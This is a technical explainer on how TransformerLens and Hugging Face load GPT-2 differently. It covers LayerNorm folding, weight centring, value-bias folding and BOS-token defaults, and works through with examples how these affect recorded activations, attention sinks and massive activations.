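# How weight processing and tokenisation defaults in TransformerLens and Hugging Face affect apparent anomalies in GPT-2

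## What do TransformerLens and Hugging Face each do when they load GPT-2?

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It computes a probability for every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The smallest version, GPT-2 small, has about 124 million parameters and runs on a laptop. It has become a standard model to study in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a trained model's algorithms from its weights and internal activations.

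Most researchers load GPT-2 through one of two Python libraries. Hugging Face Transformers is a general library for running and training models, and TransformerLens is a smaller one for examining their internals. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022 because, as he explains in its README, he found plenty of open tools for using or training models but very few for studying how they work after he left the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. Both libraries start from the same published GPT-2 parameters, but they can hold different numbers in memory and feed the model different tokens for the same sentence. A researcher who sees something odd in one library may therefore fail to find it in the other.

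### A forward pass through GPT-2 small

A forward pass is one run of the model, from tokens to predictions. Take the text "The quick brown fox". The tokenizer, a separate program with a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, splits it into four tokens and returns an integer id for each. For every token GPT-2 then looks up two vectors, each 768 numbers long. The token embedding, a row of the matrix `W_E`, depends on which token it is. The position embedding, a row of `W_pos`, depends on where the token stands, counting from position 0, and there are 1,024 of these rows because GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens. The sum of the two starts the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position:

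`x[i] = W_E[token at i] + W_pos[i]`

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention step followed by an MLP step (a multilayer perceptron, a small two-stage neural network). Each step reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so the final vector in the stream is the sum of the embeddings and every step's output.

Before each attention and MLP step stands a LayerNorm, which brings the vector to a standard scale. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the reference page for the library's older model class, breaks it into four operations on an input `x0`:

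1. `x1 = x0 − mean(x0)`
2. `x2 = x1 / sqrt(mean(x1²))`
3. `x3 = x2 · w`
4. `x4 = x3 + b`

The mean is over the 768 coordinates, and `w` and `b` are a learned scale and bias with one entry per coordinate. (Working code also adds a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero.) The first two operations have no learned parameters. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, and the division then scales the result to length √768, about 27.7. A residual-stream vector a hundred times longer than its neighbours therefore has the same length as they do after the division. GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorms, two in each layer and one at the end.

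Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each layer has 12 attention heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies the normalised vector at every position by three matrices of its own, adding a bias each time. The results are a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long:

`q = LN(x) W_Q + b_Q`, `k = LN(x) W_K + b_K`, `v = LN(x) W_V + b_V`

The attention score for a query at position *i* and a key at position *j* is the dot product of the two vectors divided by √64, which is 8. The model discards every score where *j* comes after *i*, so that no position receives information from later text. A softmax then exponentiates each query's remaining scores and divides each result by their sum, producing weights that add up to 1. These weights form the attention pattern. In the example, the token " fox" at position 3 spreads its weight over four positions. The token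 "The" at position 0 can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is exactly 1 in every head, as it would be for the first token of any text.

The head then averages the values using these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix `W_O`, which brings it back to 768 numbers. The layer sums the outputs of its 12 heads and one shared output bias `b_O`, then adds the total to the residual stream. The MLP handles each position separately. It expands the normalised vector to 3,072 numbers with `W_in`, applies a nonlinear function, compresses the result with `W_out`, and adds it to the stream.

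GPT-2 applies a final LayerNorm after the twelfth layer. The unembedding matrix `W_U` then turns the 768 numbers at each position into 50,257 logits, one score per vocabulary entry, and a final softmax converts the logits to probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

`W_Q`, `W_K`, `W_V`, `W_in` and `W_U` are reading weights, which take their input from the residual stream, always through a LayerNorm. `W_E`, `W_pos`, `W_O` and `W_out` are writing weights, which add their output to the stream.

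### The anomalies in question

Researchers who record these quantities in GPT-2 find two patterns that look like faults. One is the attention sink, a position that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. The sink is usually position 0, and many GPT-2 heads put most of their attention weight on it even when the first token has no evident relevance to the next word.

A massive activation is a residual-stream value that is orders of magnitude larger than typical values. In GPT-2 small, they occur mainly at position 0, in a few of the 768 coordinates.

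Loading conventions can affect both patterns. Tokenisation determines which token is at position 0, and the exact value of a residual-stream coordinate depends on whether the library has shifted the weights that write to it.

### What each library does to the weights

Hugging Face loads GPT-2's stored parameters, the raw weights, without changing them. On request, it returns the attention patterns and the residual stream between layers. To get most other quantities, such as one head's queries, a user has to attach custom code to the model. TransformerLens has built-in hooks for this, which are named points in the forward pass where a user can record or replace an activation.

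Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens had their own implementation of the transformer, the class `HookedTransformer`. Its loading function, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, copied the Hugging Face parameters into that implementation and changed the layout: Hugging Face keeps the queries, keys and values of a GPT-2 layer in one combined matrix, whereas TransformerLens gives each head a separate 768-by-64 matrix for each of the three. So far this is only a change of shape. By default, though, the function also rewrote the values, with the aim of making the weights easier to interpret. TransformerLens documents four such rewrites, each with its reason:

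- **LayerNorm folding** moves LayerNorm's learned scale and bias into the linear layer that follows. Someone who inspects a raw `W_Q` on its own misses a scaling that always acts just before it; after folding, the matrix includes that scaling and the LayerNorm only centres and normalises.
- **Centring the writing weights** removes the mean from whatever they add to the residual stream. Every reading weight sits behind a LayerNorm that subtracts the mean anyway, so this part of the output never had any effect.
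- **Centring the unembedding** removes the part of `W_U` that raises or lowers all logits together. A component that adds the same amount to every logit changes no prediction, yet with raw weights it can look as if it contributes to a particular word.
- **Value-bias folding** moves each head's constant value bias into the layer's shared output bias. Because attention weights sum to 1, that bias adds the same vector whichever positions the head attends to, and so carries no information about what the head is doing.

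A fifth rewrite, which refactors each head's pairs of attention matrices into a more even form, is available but off by default.

The same loading function also sets a tokenisation default. When a user passes a string, `HookedTransformer` prepends a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which for GPT-2 is the end-of-text token, id 50256. The Hugging Face tokenizer for GPT-2 doesn't add a BOS token unless the user asks for it. The TransformerLens developers report that even in models trained without a BOS token, attention heads often use the first position as a resting place and lose information from the token there. They prepend a BOS token by default because results seem better when the first token is dispensable.

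The two defaults are easy to confuse because TransformerLens 2 also offers a loading function called `from_pretrained_no_processing`, which turns off all the weight rewrites but leaves the BOS setting at its default. A researcher who calls it to reproduce Hugging Face and then passes a string gets raw weights but also an extra BOS token.

### The defaults by version

In the table, "as loaded" means immediately after the loading call. Compatibility mode is the TransformerLens 3 setting that restores the weight processing of earlier versions.

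| Default | Hugging Face | TransformerLens 2 (`HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`) | TransformerLens 3 (`TransformerBridge`), as loaded | TransformerLens 3 (`TransformerBridge`), compatibility mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm folding | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Centring of writing weights | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Centring of the unembedding | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Value-bias folding | No | Yes | No | Yes |
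| BOS token on string input | No | Yes | Yes, except in `generate()` | Yes, except in `generate()` |

The entries for version 3 come from TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* and *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, which lists each processing switch. The exception in the last row is `generate()`, the method that samples new text. According to its documentation, `generate()` accepts the BOS argument but does not apply it, because the underlying model expects tokens in the tokenizer's own format and an override can degrade the output without warning. A bridge may therefore generate text from one token sequence and record activations on another, even for the same prompt.

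The BOS default is stored in the model's configuration, and the code for a particular architecture can change it. Printing the result of `to_str_tokens`, which lists the tokens as text, shows whether a BOS token was added for a given model.

### What changed on 17 April 2026

The two middle columns of TransformerLens defaults differ because the library changed its design. Previously, the developers had to map every new architecture into their single implementation, and any divergence from the Hugging Face version could cause bugs. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced the replacement, `TransformerBridge`, on 17 April 2026. This class keeps the Hugging Face model and wraps it in an adapter that places hooks on its parts. It supported 48 architectures at release, while version 2.0 had supported roughly two dozen model families.

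TransformerLens 3.0 wraps the original model and leaves its weights unchanged by default. Users who want the weights rewritten can call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading.

For an existing notebook the effect depends on its loading line. Larson states that old code continues to run, so installing version 3.0 and still calling `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` should give processed weights as before. The numbers change when the researcher moves to the recommended loader. In the migration guide of TransformerLens the developers set the two calls side by side:

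`HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")`

`TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2")`

The first returns a model with processed weights and the second a model with raw weights. Everything below that line can stay the same, including the call that records the activations, so the same notebook can produce a different residual stream without an error message. An old hook name such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` will probably work on a plain bridge and return activations in raw coordinates. In the TransformerLens source code, the bridge registers the old names as soon as it exists, and the migration guide shows an old name and its new equivalent returning the same tensor. However, the developers write on the compatibility page that the old names become available only once compatibility mode is on, which would make an outdated notebook fail visibly.

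Compatibility mode restores the old numbers, but it alters the weights in place and cannot undo the change, so anyone comparing raw and processed weights should load the model twice. The developers also warn against enabling it twice on the same bridge.

These defaults do not appear to have changed in later releases of version 3. Larson listed `n_ctx` and `n_devices` among the loading options that 3.0 removed. The bridge reference includes both, so it describes a later 3.x release, and its defaults for processing and for the BOS token match those in the table. The commit log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a mirror of the repository, also shows multi-GPU loading among the later additions. In TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the developers mark `HookedTransformer` as deprecated and plan to remove it in the next major version, after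 which the raw-weights column will describe what most users get.

### A bridge that matches Hugging Face, on different tokens

According to the TransformerLens README, "logits and activations match HF" on a bridge with default settings. The weights give matching results for the same sequence of tokens, but by default the bridge does not build the same sequence as Hugging Face.

For the string "The quick brown fox", the Hugging Face tokenizer returns four ids, and the recorded residual stream has four positions. The bridge's `to_tokens` method adds the end-of-text token (id 50256) at the start, so its recorded stream has five. "The" is therefore at position 0 under Hugging Face but position 1 under the bridge, and it receives a different position embedding before the first layer. Under the bridge, every word can also attend to the added token. A strong attention sink that appears on "The"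 under Hugging Face may appear on the end-of-text token under the bridge, even though both models have identical weights. Compatibility mode doesn't remove this difference because it changes only weights and hook names.

A smaller discrepancy can remain even when the weights and tokens match. To record attention scores, the bridge makes the model use a step-by-step attention routine that Hugging Face calls "eager". Hugging Face usually defaults to "sdpa", a faster routine that does the same arithmetic in a different order. The developers put the resulting drift at about 0.001 in 32-bit precision in a source code comment, and advise loading the Hugging Face model with the eager routine for a fair comparison. This rounding difference is too small to explain an attention sink or a coordinate in the thousands.

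### Rewriting the parameters and changing the input

When Hugging Face and TransformerLens 2 are given the same string, both the weights and the tokens differ, so either or both could cause a difference in the results. TransformerLens 3 allows the two causes to be tested separately, because a bridge as loaded differs from Hugging Face only in the tokens, and enabling compatibility mode then changes only the weights.

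Weight processing replaces the parameters with others that compute the same probabilities from the same tokens. Some intermediate values change, and all the logits at each position shift by the same amount, but the most likely next token and the loss (the model's average error in predicting the text) stay the same, apart from rounding. An anomaly that appears or disappears under processing therefore results from how the library expresses the computation.

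Adding a BOS token doesn't change GPT-2's parameters, but it changes the input sequence, so the attention patterns, residual stream and predictions can all differ at every word. The input can also differ in its padding, the filler tokens that bring the texts in a batch to equal length. By default, `HookedTransformer` pads on the right, while the bridge pads a list of strings on the left when it runs the model. A researcher can rule out input differences by tokenising the text once and passing the same ids to both libraries, because the BOS default applies only to strings.

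## Which weights are changed, and why do the predictions stay the same?

TransformerLens can rewrite GPT-2's parameters without changing its predictions because many different sets of parameters compute the same function. For example, if LayerNorm's learned scale and bias both double and every entry of the matrix after it halves, the output of the matrix multiplication stays the same. Each step of weight processing replaces the current parameters with a particular equivalent set.

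The version 2 source code, listed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, first folds every LayerNorm into the weights that follow it and centres those weights. It then centres the weights that write to the residual stream, centres the unembedding and finally folds the value biases. Version 3 took its functions from this code and keeps the order, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*.

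*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that in September 2026, TransformerLens 4.0.0 removed `HookedTransformer`, the last class that processed weights by default. Many published results on GPT-2 date from when processing was the default, so the algebra still matters for interpreting them.

### Folding LayerNorm into the reading weights

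As before, `x2` is the vector after LayerNorm has centred and normalised its input, and `w` and `b` are the learned scale and bias. A reading matrix `W` with its own bias `B` comes next, so the layer computes

`(x2 · w + b) W + B = x2 (w · W) + (b W + B)`

where `w · W` means that row *i* of the matrix is multiplied by the *i*-th entry of the scale. The right-hand side contains no separate scale or LayerNorm bias. TransformerLens therefore stores

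`W_eff = w · W` and `b_eff = B + b W`

and leaves a LayerNorm that only centres and normalises. The folding works because everything in LayerNorm after the division is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant, as *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) points out. Two affine maps in a row always combine into one. The division depends on the input, so no fixed matrix can absorb it.

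In each layer of GPT-2 small, the first LayerNorm feeds the query, key and value matrices of all 12 heads, so its scale goes into 36 matrices. The second feeds `W_in`, and the model's final LayerNorm feeds the unembedding `W_U`.

The code calculates the new bias before it rescales the matrix. LayerNorm adds `b` after scaling by `w`, so `b` must be multiplied by the original `W`. If the steps were reversed, the bias term would be `b (w · W)`, which wrongly scales `b` by `w`.

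Folding also includes a centring step. The vector `x2` has mean zero, so its entries sum to zero. Adding a constant `c` to every entry in a column of `W_eff` changes that column's result by `c` times this sum, which is nothing. TransformerLens uses this freedom to subtract each column's mean:

`W_eff[:, k] = W_eff[:, k] − mean(W_eff[:, k])`

The folding function centres the reading weights, and the loading call has no separate option to turn this off. A user who sets `center_writing_weights=False` but leaves folding on still gets centred reading weights.

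### An example with three numbers

Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates instead of 768 and holds (1, 2, 6). LayerNorm has scale (2, 1, 0.5) and bias (0, 1, 0), and the reading matrix has a single column, (1, 1, 2), and no bias.

The mean of the input is 3, and subtracting it leaves (−2, −1, 3). The squares average 14/3, so the standard deviation is 2.160 and the normalised vector is (−0.926, −0.463, 1.389). Multiplying by the scale gives (−1.852, −0.463, 0.694), and adding the bias gives (−1.852, 0.537, 0.694). The dot product with the column is −1.852 + 0.537 + 1.389 = 0.074.

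Folding changes the column to (2 × 1, 1 × 1, 0.5 × 2) = (2, 1, 1) and the bias to 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1. Subtracting the new column's mean, 1.333, gives (0.667, −0.333, −0.333).

| Weights | Vector that reaches the column | Column | Bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (−1.852, 0.537, 0.694) | (1, 1, 2) | 0 | 0.074 |
| Folded | (−0.926, −0.463, 1.389) | (2, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.074 |
| Folded and centred | (−0.926, −0.463, 1.389) | (0.667, −0.333, −0.333) | 1 | 0.074 |

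Centring is safe only after folding. Without folding, LayerNorm's scale and bias change the vector before it reaches the raw column, so the vector's mean isn't zero. If a researcher centres the raw column to (−0.333, −0.333, 0.667) and keeps the full LayerNorm, the result is 0.901.

### Centring what the layers write

The next step applies to the other side of the residual stream. Since every reader subtracts the stream's mean first, TransformerLens can remove it in advance by subtracting the mean of each row in the writing matrices:

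`W_writing[i] = W_writing[i] − mean(W_writing[i])`

Suppose a layer adds (3, 0, 0) to the stream in the example. The stream becomes (4, 2, 6), and the next LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 4 to get (0, −2, 2). With centring, the stream starts at (−2, −1, 3) and the layer adds (2, −1, −1), so the sum is (0, −2, 2). Its mean is zero, so the next LayerNorm's subtraction leaves it unchanged. LayerNorm also divides by the same standard deviation in both cases, since shifting every coordinate by the same amount doesn't change their spread.

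*Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) gives the general argument for models that, like GPT-2, normalise before each layer. Adding the same constant to every component of the stream, at any depth, doesn't affect the output. The stream has mean zero throughout if and only if the initial embedding and the output of every layer have mean zero, so the biases need centring as well as the matrices. The TransformerLens version 3 guide mentions only the attention and MLP output matrices at this step, but the version 2 code centres `W_E`, `W_pos`, `W_O`, `b_O`, `W_out` and `b_out`. Leaving one out wouldn't change the predictions, but the stream could then have a non-zero mean.

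### Centring the unembedding

By this point the unembedding has absorbed the scale and bias of the final LayerNorm. GPT-2 has no output bias, so folding creates one, `b_U`, with an entry for each of the 50,257 tokens. `W_U` is a reading matrix, so the mean of each column (the 768 numbers for one token) has also been subtracted from that column.

TransformerLens now centres the matrix in the other direction. For each of the 768 coordinates it subtracts the average over the vocabulary, and it does the same to `b_U`. Each logit then changes by the same amount `c`, the average of all the logits at that position. This constant cancels in the softmax:

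`exp(z_t − c) / Σ_s exp(z_s − c) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)`

The logits now average zero at every position. The second centring doesn't undo the first, because it subtracts the average of all the columns from each token's column, and the average of columns with mean zero also has mean zero.

`center_unembed` is the only default step that changes GPT-2's logits. In the version 3 guide, the developers advise against using compatibility mode to match Hugging Face's logits because "Folding changes weights". Judging by the algebra above, the mismatch comes from `center_unembed` instead, because LayerNorm folding doesn't change the logits. A user who needs both folded weights and Hugging Face's exact logits can turn off `center_unembed` and keep the other defaults.

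### Moving the value biases

A head's output at position *i* is an average of value vectors, with weights `A_ij` from the attention pattern. Each value vector includes the same bias `b_V`, and the average is

`Σ_j A_ij (v_j + b_V) = Σ_j A_ij v_j + b_V Σ_j A_ij = Σ_j A_ij v_j + b_V`

since the weights sum to 1. The bias then goes through the output matrix and lands in the residual stream as a constant vector. TransformerLens adds up these vectors for the 12 heads in a layer, puts the total in the shared output bias, and sets `b_V` to zero:

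`b_O_new = b_O + Σ_h b_V[h] W_O[h]`

Because this step comes last, the `b_V` in the formula is GPT-2's original value bias plus the LayerNorm bias multiplied by `W_V`, which folding has already added. The processed `b_O` therefore combines three constants that the raw model keeps separate: the original output bias, the original value biases, and the part of the LayerNorm bias that reaches the values. It still has mean zero because `W_O` was centred two steps earlier. The argument holds only when the attention weights sum to 1, so it fails if a researcher edits an attention pattern and changes that total.

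### Refactoring the attention matrices

The optional fifth step uses a larger freedom. Biases aside, an attention score depends on `W_Q` and `W_K` only through their product `W_Q W_Kᵀ`. For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix `M`,

`(W_Q M)(W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ`

so a head can have endlessly many different query and key matrices and still produce the same scores. The same applies to `W_V` and `W_O`, whose product determines what the head copies from one position to another.

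When a user sets `refactor_factored_attn_matrices=True`, TransformerLens picks one pair using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as `U S Vᵀ`, where the columns of `U` and `V` are perpendicular and have norm 1, and `S` is diagonal. For the value-output product, the library sets `W_V = U S` and `W_O = Vᵀ`. The new `W_O` preserves norms, so the 64-number average inside the head has the same norm as the 768-number vector that the head adds to the stream. For the query-key product, the library splits `S` evenly between the two matrices, setting `W_Q = U √S` and `W_K = V √S`, since there is no obvious reason to treat queries and keys differently.

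The query and key biases also contribute to the scores, so the library appends each bias to its matrix as a 769th row, as though the input had an extra coordinate that always equals 1, and then refactors the larger matrices. The developers describe the method as experimental and leave it off by default because it is slow and matters only for a narrow kind of research.

### When the steps are not exact

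GPT-2 meets every condition these derivations need, but some other models don't. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* lists the version 3 code that checks these conditions. OLMo 2 normalises a layer's output instead of its input, so the library turns off folding and writing-weight centring for it. Some models apply a soft cap that squeezes large logits towards a limit. A constant added before the cap no longer cancels, so the library skips centring the unembedding for these models. In models with RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that never subtracts the mean, the library can fold the scale but can't centre the reading or writing weights.

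Rounding affects GPT-2 too. The identities hold exactly for real numbers, but a computer rounds each product and sum, so a folded matrix gives different results from the two parts it replaced. In 32-bit precision the differences are tiny. If a user asks for a lower precision with folding on, TransformerLens logs a warning recommending that the model be loaded without processing.

### Comparing weight norms across layers

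Although the predictions survive, statistics computed from the weights may not. A common one is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which researchers use to compare the size of weights in different layers. Folding changes it for every reading matrix:

`‖w · W‖² = Σ_i w_i² ‖W[i]‖²`

If a layer's scale is 0.5 everywhere, folding halves the norm of its reading matrices. Centring also lowers the norm, but usually by far less. In a column of 768 unrelated numbers scattered around zero, the mean accounts on average for 1/768 of the squared length, so removing it shortens the column by less than 0.1%. The three-number example exaggerates this effect. Folding leaves its column's length at 2.45, and centring reduces it to 0.82.

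Writing matrices undergo only the centring by default, so their norms should hardly move unless their rows have unusually large means.

This lets us judge which published comparisons depend on the library's settings. *Basic facts about language model internals 1*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, plots weight norms by depth for the GPT-2 family. The norms of the writing weights grow with depth. Those of the reading weights either stay level or start very large, drop quickly and then stay level. The growth in the writing norms should appear with either library. The level reading norms may not, because the post treats LayerNorm's scale as a separate parameter and presumably leaves it out of the norms. In block 5 of GPT-2 medium, the scale values cluster around 0.45, with outliers towards zero. Folding would roughly halve the reading norms there and nearly remove the coordinates whose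 scale is close to zero. If the typical scale rises or falls with depth, reading norms that are level for the raw weights will slope for the processed weights.

Folding complicated one such comparison in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. The post reports that the norm of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost a factor of five in total. It looks for the cause in the weights and finds that the norm of `W_V W_O` increases at about the same rate as the attention layers' output. However, the post used TransformerLens's defaults, so `W_V` included the LayerNorm scale. A footnote acknowledges that some or all of the growth could come from that scale.

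The Conjecture plots make this possibility more plausible. Writing weights grew much less with depth in GPT-2 large and XL than in the small and medium models, so `W_V` or the scale could also contribute in XL. Plotting raw `W_V`, raw `W_O` and the scale separately for each layer would settle the question.

The folded matrix's norm is more useful for studying what a layer computes, because the split between scale and matrix is arbitrary. Multiplying `w` and `b` by 10 and dividing `W` by 10 changes the raw norms but not the folded norm or the layer's output. The split can matter for studying training, though. Many training setups apply weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the matrices but not to LayerNorm's parameters. Training can then make a layer more sensitive by increasing the scale, which isn't penalised, and the folded weights don't show whether the scale or the matrix grew.

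Two problems remain when comparing the norms of folded weights. The norm of `W_Q` alone still depends on an arbitrary choice of `M`, so the norm of `W_Q W_Kᵀ` is safer to compare. Folding also leaves the division by the standard deviation outside the weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which measures connections between a model's components from folded and centred weights, describes this division as a single factor at each position, `1/σ(x)`, that multiplies every coordinate a layer reads. This factor shrinks as the residual stream grows, so a writing matrix in a late layer may need a larger norm than one in an earlier layer to have the same effect on the next component that reads from the stream. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* argues that the variance term is useful because it makes some effects conditional on a token's position.

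### GPT-2's shared embedding matrix

GPT-2 uses row *t* of `W_E` as the embedding of token *t*, and calculates that token's logit from the same row and the final residual stream. In the raw weights, `W_U` is therefore the transpose of `W_E`.

Processing treats the two uses differently. If `e` is the shared vector for a token and `w_f` is the scale of the final LayerNorm, the processed versions are

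`W_E: e − mean(e)`

`W_U: w_f · e − mean(w_f · e) − a`

where `a` is the average over the vocabulary of the scaled and centred vectors. The first has only lost its mean, while the second has also had its coordinates stretched or shrunk by the final LayerNorm and has lost whatever all tokens have in common.

With the earlier numbers, a token's embedding and unembedding start as the same vector, (1, 1, 2), and the final LayerNorm has the scale (2, 1, 0.5). After processing, the embedding is (−0.333, −0.333, 0.667) and the unembedding, before subtracting `a`, is (0.667, −0.333, −0.333). Their cosine similarity, which ranges from 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction to −1 for opposite ones, falls from 1 to −0.5. A 768-dimensional vector with a more even scale should change less, but the embedding and unembedding matrices will no longer match.

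The processed model needs separate input and output embedding matrices because a change to a shared matrix would affect both the input and the output. A researcher who inspects only the processed weights therefore cannot infer from the two matrices that OpenAI trained separate embeddings, or that GPT-2 represents a word differently when reading it and when predicting it. The second matrix adds 38.6 million numbers to a model with about 124 million parameters.

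### Is removing the mean useful?

TransformerLens's early notes on weight processing explain that centring the writing weights removes one dimension from the residual stream, but express doubt that this is useful. The version 3 guide, however, recommends centring for studying residual-stream norms, because "Centered weights give the residual a meaningful zero".

The guide's claim has a precise justification. Two residual vectors that differ only by a constant in every coordinate are the same vector to every reader in GPT-2, yet they can have very different lengths. Adding 100 to each coordinate of (1, 2, 6) raises its length from 6.4 to 178 without changing what LayerNorm passes on. In general, with `μ` for the mean and `σ` for the standard deviation,

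`‖x‖² = 768 (σ² + μ²)`

Centring sets `μ` to zero, which gives the shortest of the equivalent vectors. Its length is then √768 times the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by (ignoring the tiny constant under the square root). The study of norm growth in GPT-2 XL used this relation to convert between lengths and standard deviations.

Another reason to centre the weights is to compare their directions. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) centres them so that the cosine similarities between them average zero, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) does the same. Without centring, the reading columns (5, 4, 3) and (3, 4, 5) look almost interchangeable, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. After centring, they are (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), with a similarity of −1. The second figure is the informative one because the columns only receive vectors with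 mean zero, and on any such vector they give exactly opposite results.

Some evidence also suggests that the mean is small in real models even before it is subtracted. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) measured the angle between hidden vectors and the all-ones direction in three larger models: GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama-3 8B. The vectors were nearly perpendicular to that direction even before normalisation, including in Llama-3, whose RMSNorm never subtracts a mean. The paper concludes that the subtraction is redundant. However, it acknowledges that almost any vector with thousands of coordinates is nearly perpendicular to a given direction, and that comparison did not include GPT-2.

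The early doubt and the later recommendation are compatible. Since no layer can use the mean, removing it cannot reveal anything new about how GPT-2 computes its predictions. Removing it does make the vectors' lengths and angles reflect only what the layers can use, though the correction is probably slight for most vectors. Position 0 may be an exception, because a few enormous coordinates can shift the average of all 768. If one coordinate is 3,000 and the others average zero, the mean is about 3.9, and centring subtracts that amount from every coordinate.

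## Which recorded activations differ between the two libraries?

We can work out from the algebra of weight processing how it affects each recorded activation. To isolate this effect, we assume that both libraries receive the same token ids. *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, TransformerLens' guide to checking a bridge against Hugging Face, also calls for 32-bit precision, the eager attention routine and no dropout (the random zeroing of activations during training) on both sides. Under these conditions, a bridge as loaded typically differs from Hugging Face by less than 0.00005. The guide treats a difference of 0.0001 or more as a possible bug, but weight processing changes some activations by design.

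The table compares activations from processed weights with those from raw weights, and "same" means equal apart from rounding. It uses the hook names from `HookedTransformer`, which puts `blocks.`, the layer number and a full stop before the name of any hook inside a layer.

| Recorded quantity | Hook | Same, shifted or rescaled | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token and position embeddings | `hook_embed`, `hook_pos_embed` | Shifted: each vector loses its mean | Centring of writing weights |
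| Residual stream | `hook_resid_pre`, `hook_resid_mid`, `hook_resid_post` | Shifted: loses its mean at each position | Centring of writing weights |
| Standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by | `ln1.hook_scale` | Same | A common shift doesn't change the spread |
| LayerNorm output | `ln1.hook_normalized` | Rescaled and shifted: loses the learned scale and bias | LayerNorm folding |
| Queries and keys | `attn.hook_q`, `attn.hook_k` | Same | The folded matrices and biases include the scale and bias |
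| Attention scores and patterns | `attn.hook_attn_scores`, `attn.hook_pattern` | Same | They depend only on queries and keys |
| Values and their weighted averages | `attn.hook_v`, `attn.hook_z` | Shifted by one constant vector per head | Value-bias folding |
| One head's output | `attn.hook_result` | Shifted: loses a constant vector and its mean | Value-bias folding and centring of `W_O` |
| Whole attention layer's output | `hook_attn_out` | Shifted: loses only its mean | The value biases stay within the layer, in `b_O` |
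| MLP neurons, before and after the nonlinearity | `mlp.hook_pre`, `mlp.hook_post` | Same | The folded `W_in` and its bias include the scale and bias |
| MLP output | `hook_mlp_out` | Shifted: loses its mean | Centring of writing weights |
| Logits | Model output | Shifted by one constant at each position | Centring of the unembedding |
| Log-probabilities and loss | Computed from the logits | Same | The constant cancels in the softmax |

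An attention sink therefore has the same strength in both libraries when the tokens match. A head that puts 90% of its attention on position 0 with processed weights also does so with raw weights.

### Converting one set of activations into the other

Centring removes the mean from everything that the model writes to the residual stream, without affecting what the layers compute from it. At any depth and position, this gives

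`x_processed = x_raw − mean(x_raw)`

A researcher who has saved Hugging Face hidden states can convert them to TransformerLens's processed residual stream by subtracting each vector's mean, without loading a second model. The original hidden states can't be recovered from the processed stream alone, because the means have been removed. Logits can be converted in the same way, by subtracting their mean over the vocabulary at each position.

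Values need a constant that depends on the head, namely the bias that processing moves out of them:

`v_processed = v_raw − (b_V + b W_V)`

with raw weights on the right-hand side. The derivation in TransformerLens' *further comments* shows that `z`, the name that the library gives to a head's weighted average of values, loses exactly the same vector. Because the constant moves to `b_O`, a single head's output can look very different between the libraries while the layer's total differs only by its mean.

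Each processing option causes the differences in its own rows of the table. Turning off `center_writing_weights` keeps the mean in the residual stream, turning off `fold_value_biases` restores the raw values, and turning off `center_unembed` restores the raw logits. The raw LayerNorm output requires `fold_ln=False`.

Two differences can look numerical but come from the hooks themselves. On a plain bridge, `hook_z` returns the 12 heads' averages concatenated in one 768-number vector, while compatibility mode reshapes it into 12 vectors of 64 numbers. According to the TransformerLens compatibility guide, `hook_q_input` records the residual stream before LayerNorm, so despite its name it doesn't contain the vector that `W_Q` multiplies.

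### A coordinate of 3,000

Centring the weights that write to the residual stream is the only default step that changes the stream, so no other step could create or hide a massive activation there. In an idealised spike, where one of the 768 coordinates is 3,000 and the others are 0, centring subtracts only the mean, 3,000 / 768 = 3.9, from each coordinate. The standard deviation is 108.2.

| | Raw residual stream | Processed residual stream | After LayerNorm's centring and division |
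|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 3,000 | 2,996.1 | 27.7 |
| Every other coordinate | 0 | −3.9 | −0.036 |
| Mean | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of the vector | 3,000 | 2,998.0 | 27.7 |

The spike is about 0.13% lower and the vector is 0.07% shorter, differences too small to see in a plot of the largest activations.

Centring also has little effect when there are several spikes. If three coordinates are 3,000 and the rest are 0, the mean is 11.7, only 0.4% of each spike. Spikes of opposite sign partly cancel, which makes the mean smaller. Centring could hide a large coordinate only if the mean of all 768 were close to it, but then the coordinate wouldn't have stood out before centring. Centring can't create a huge coordinate from small ones, because the mean of small coordinates is also small.

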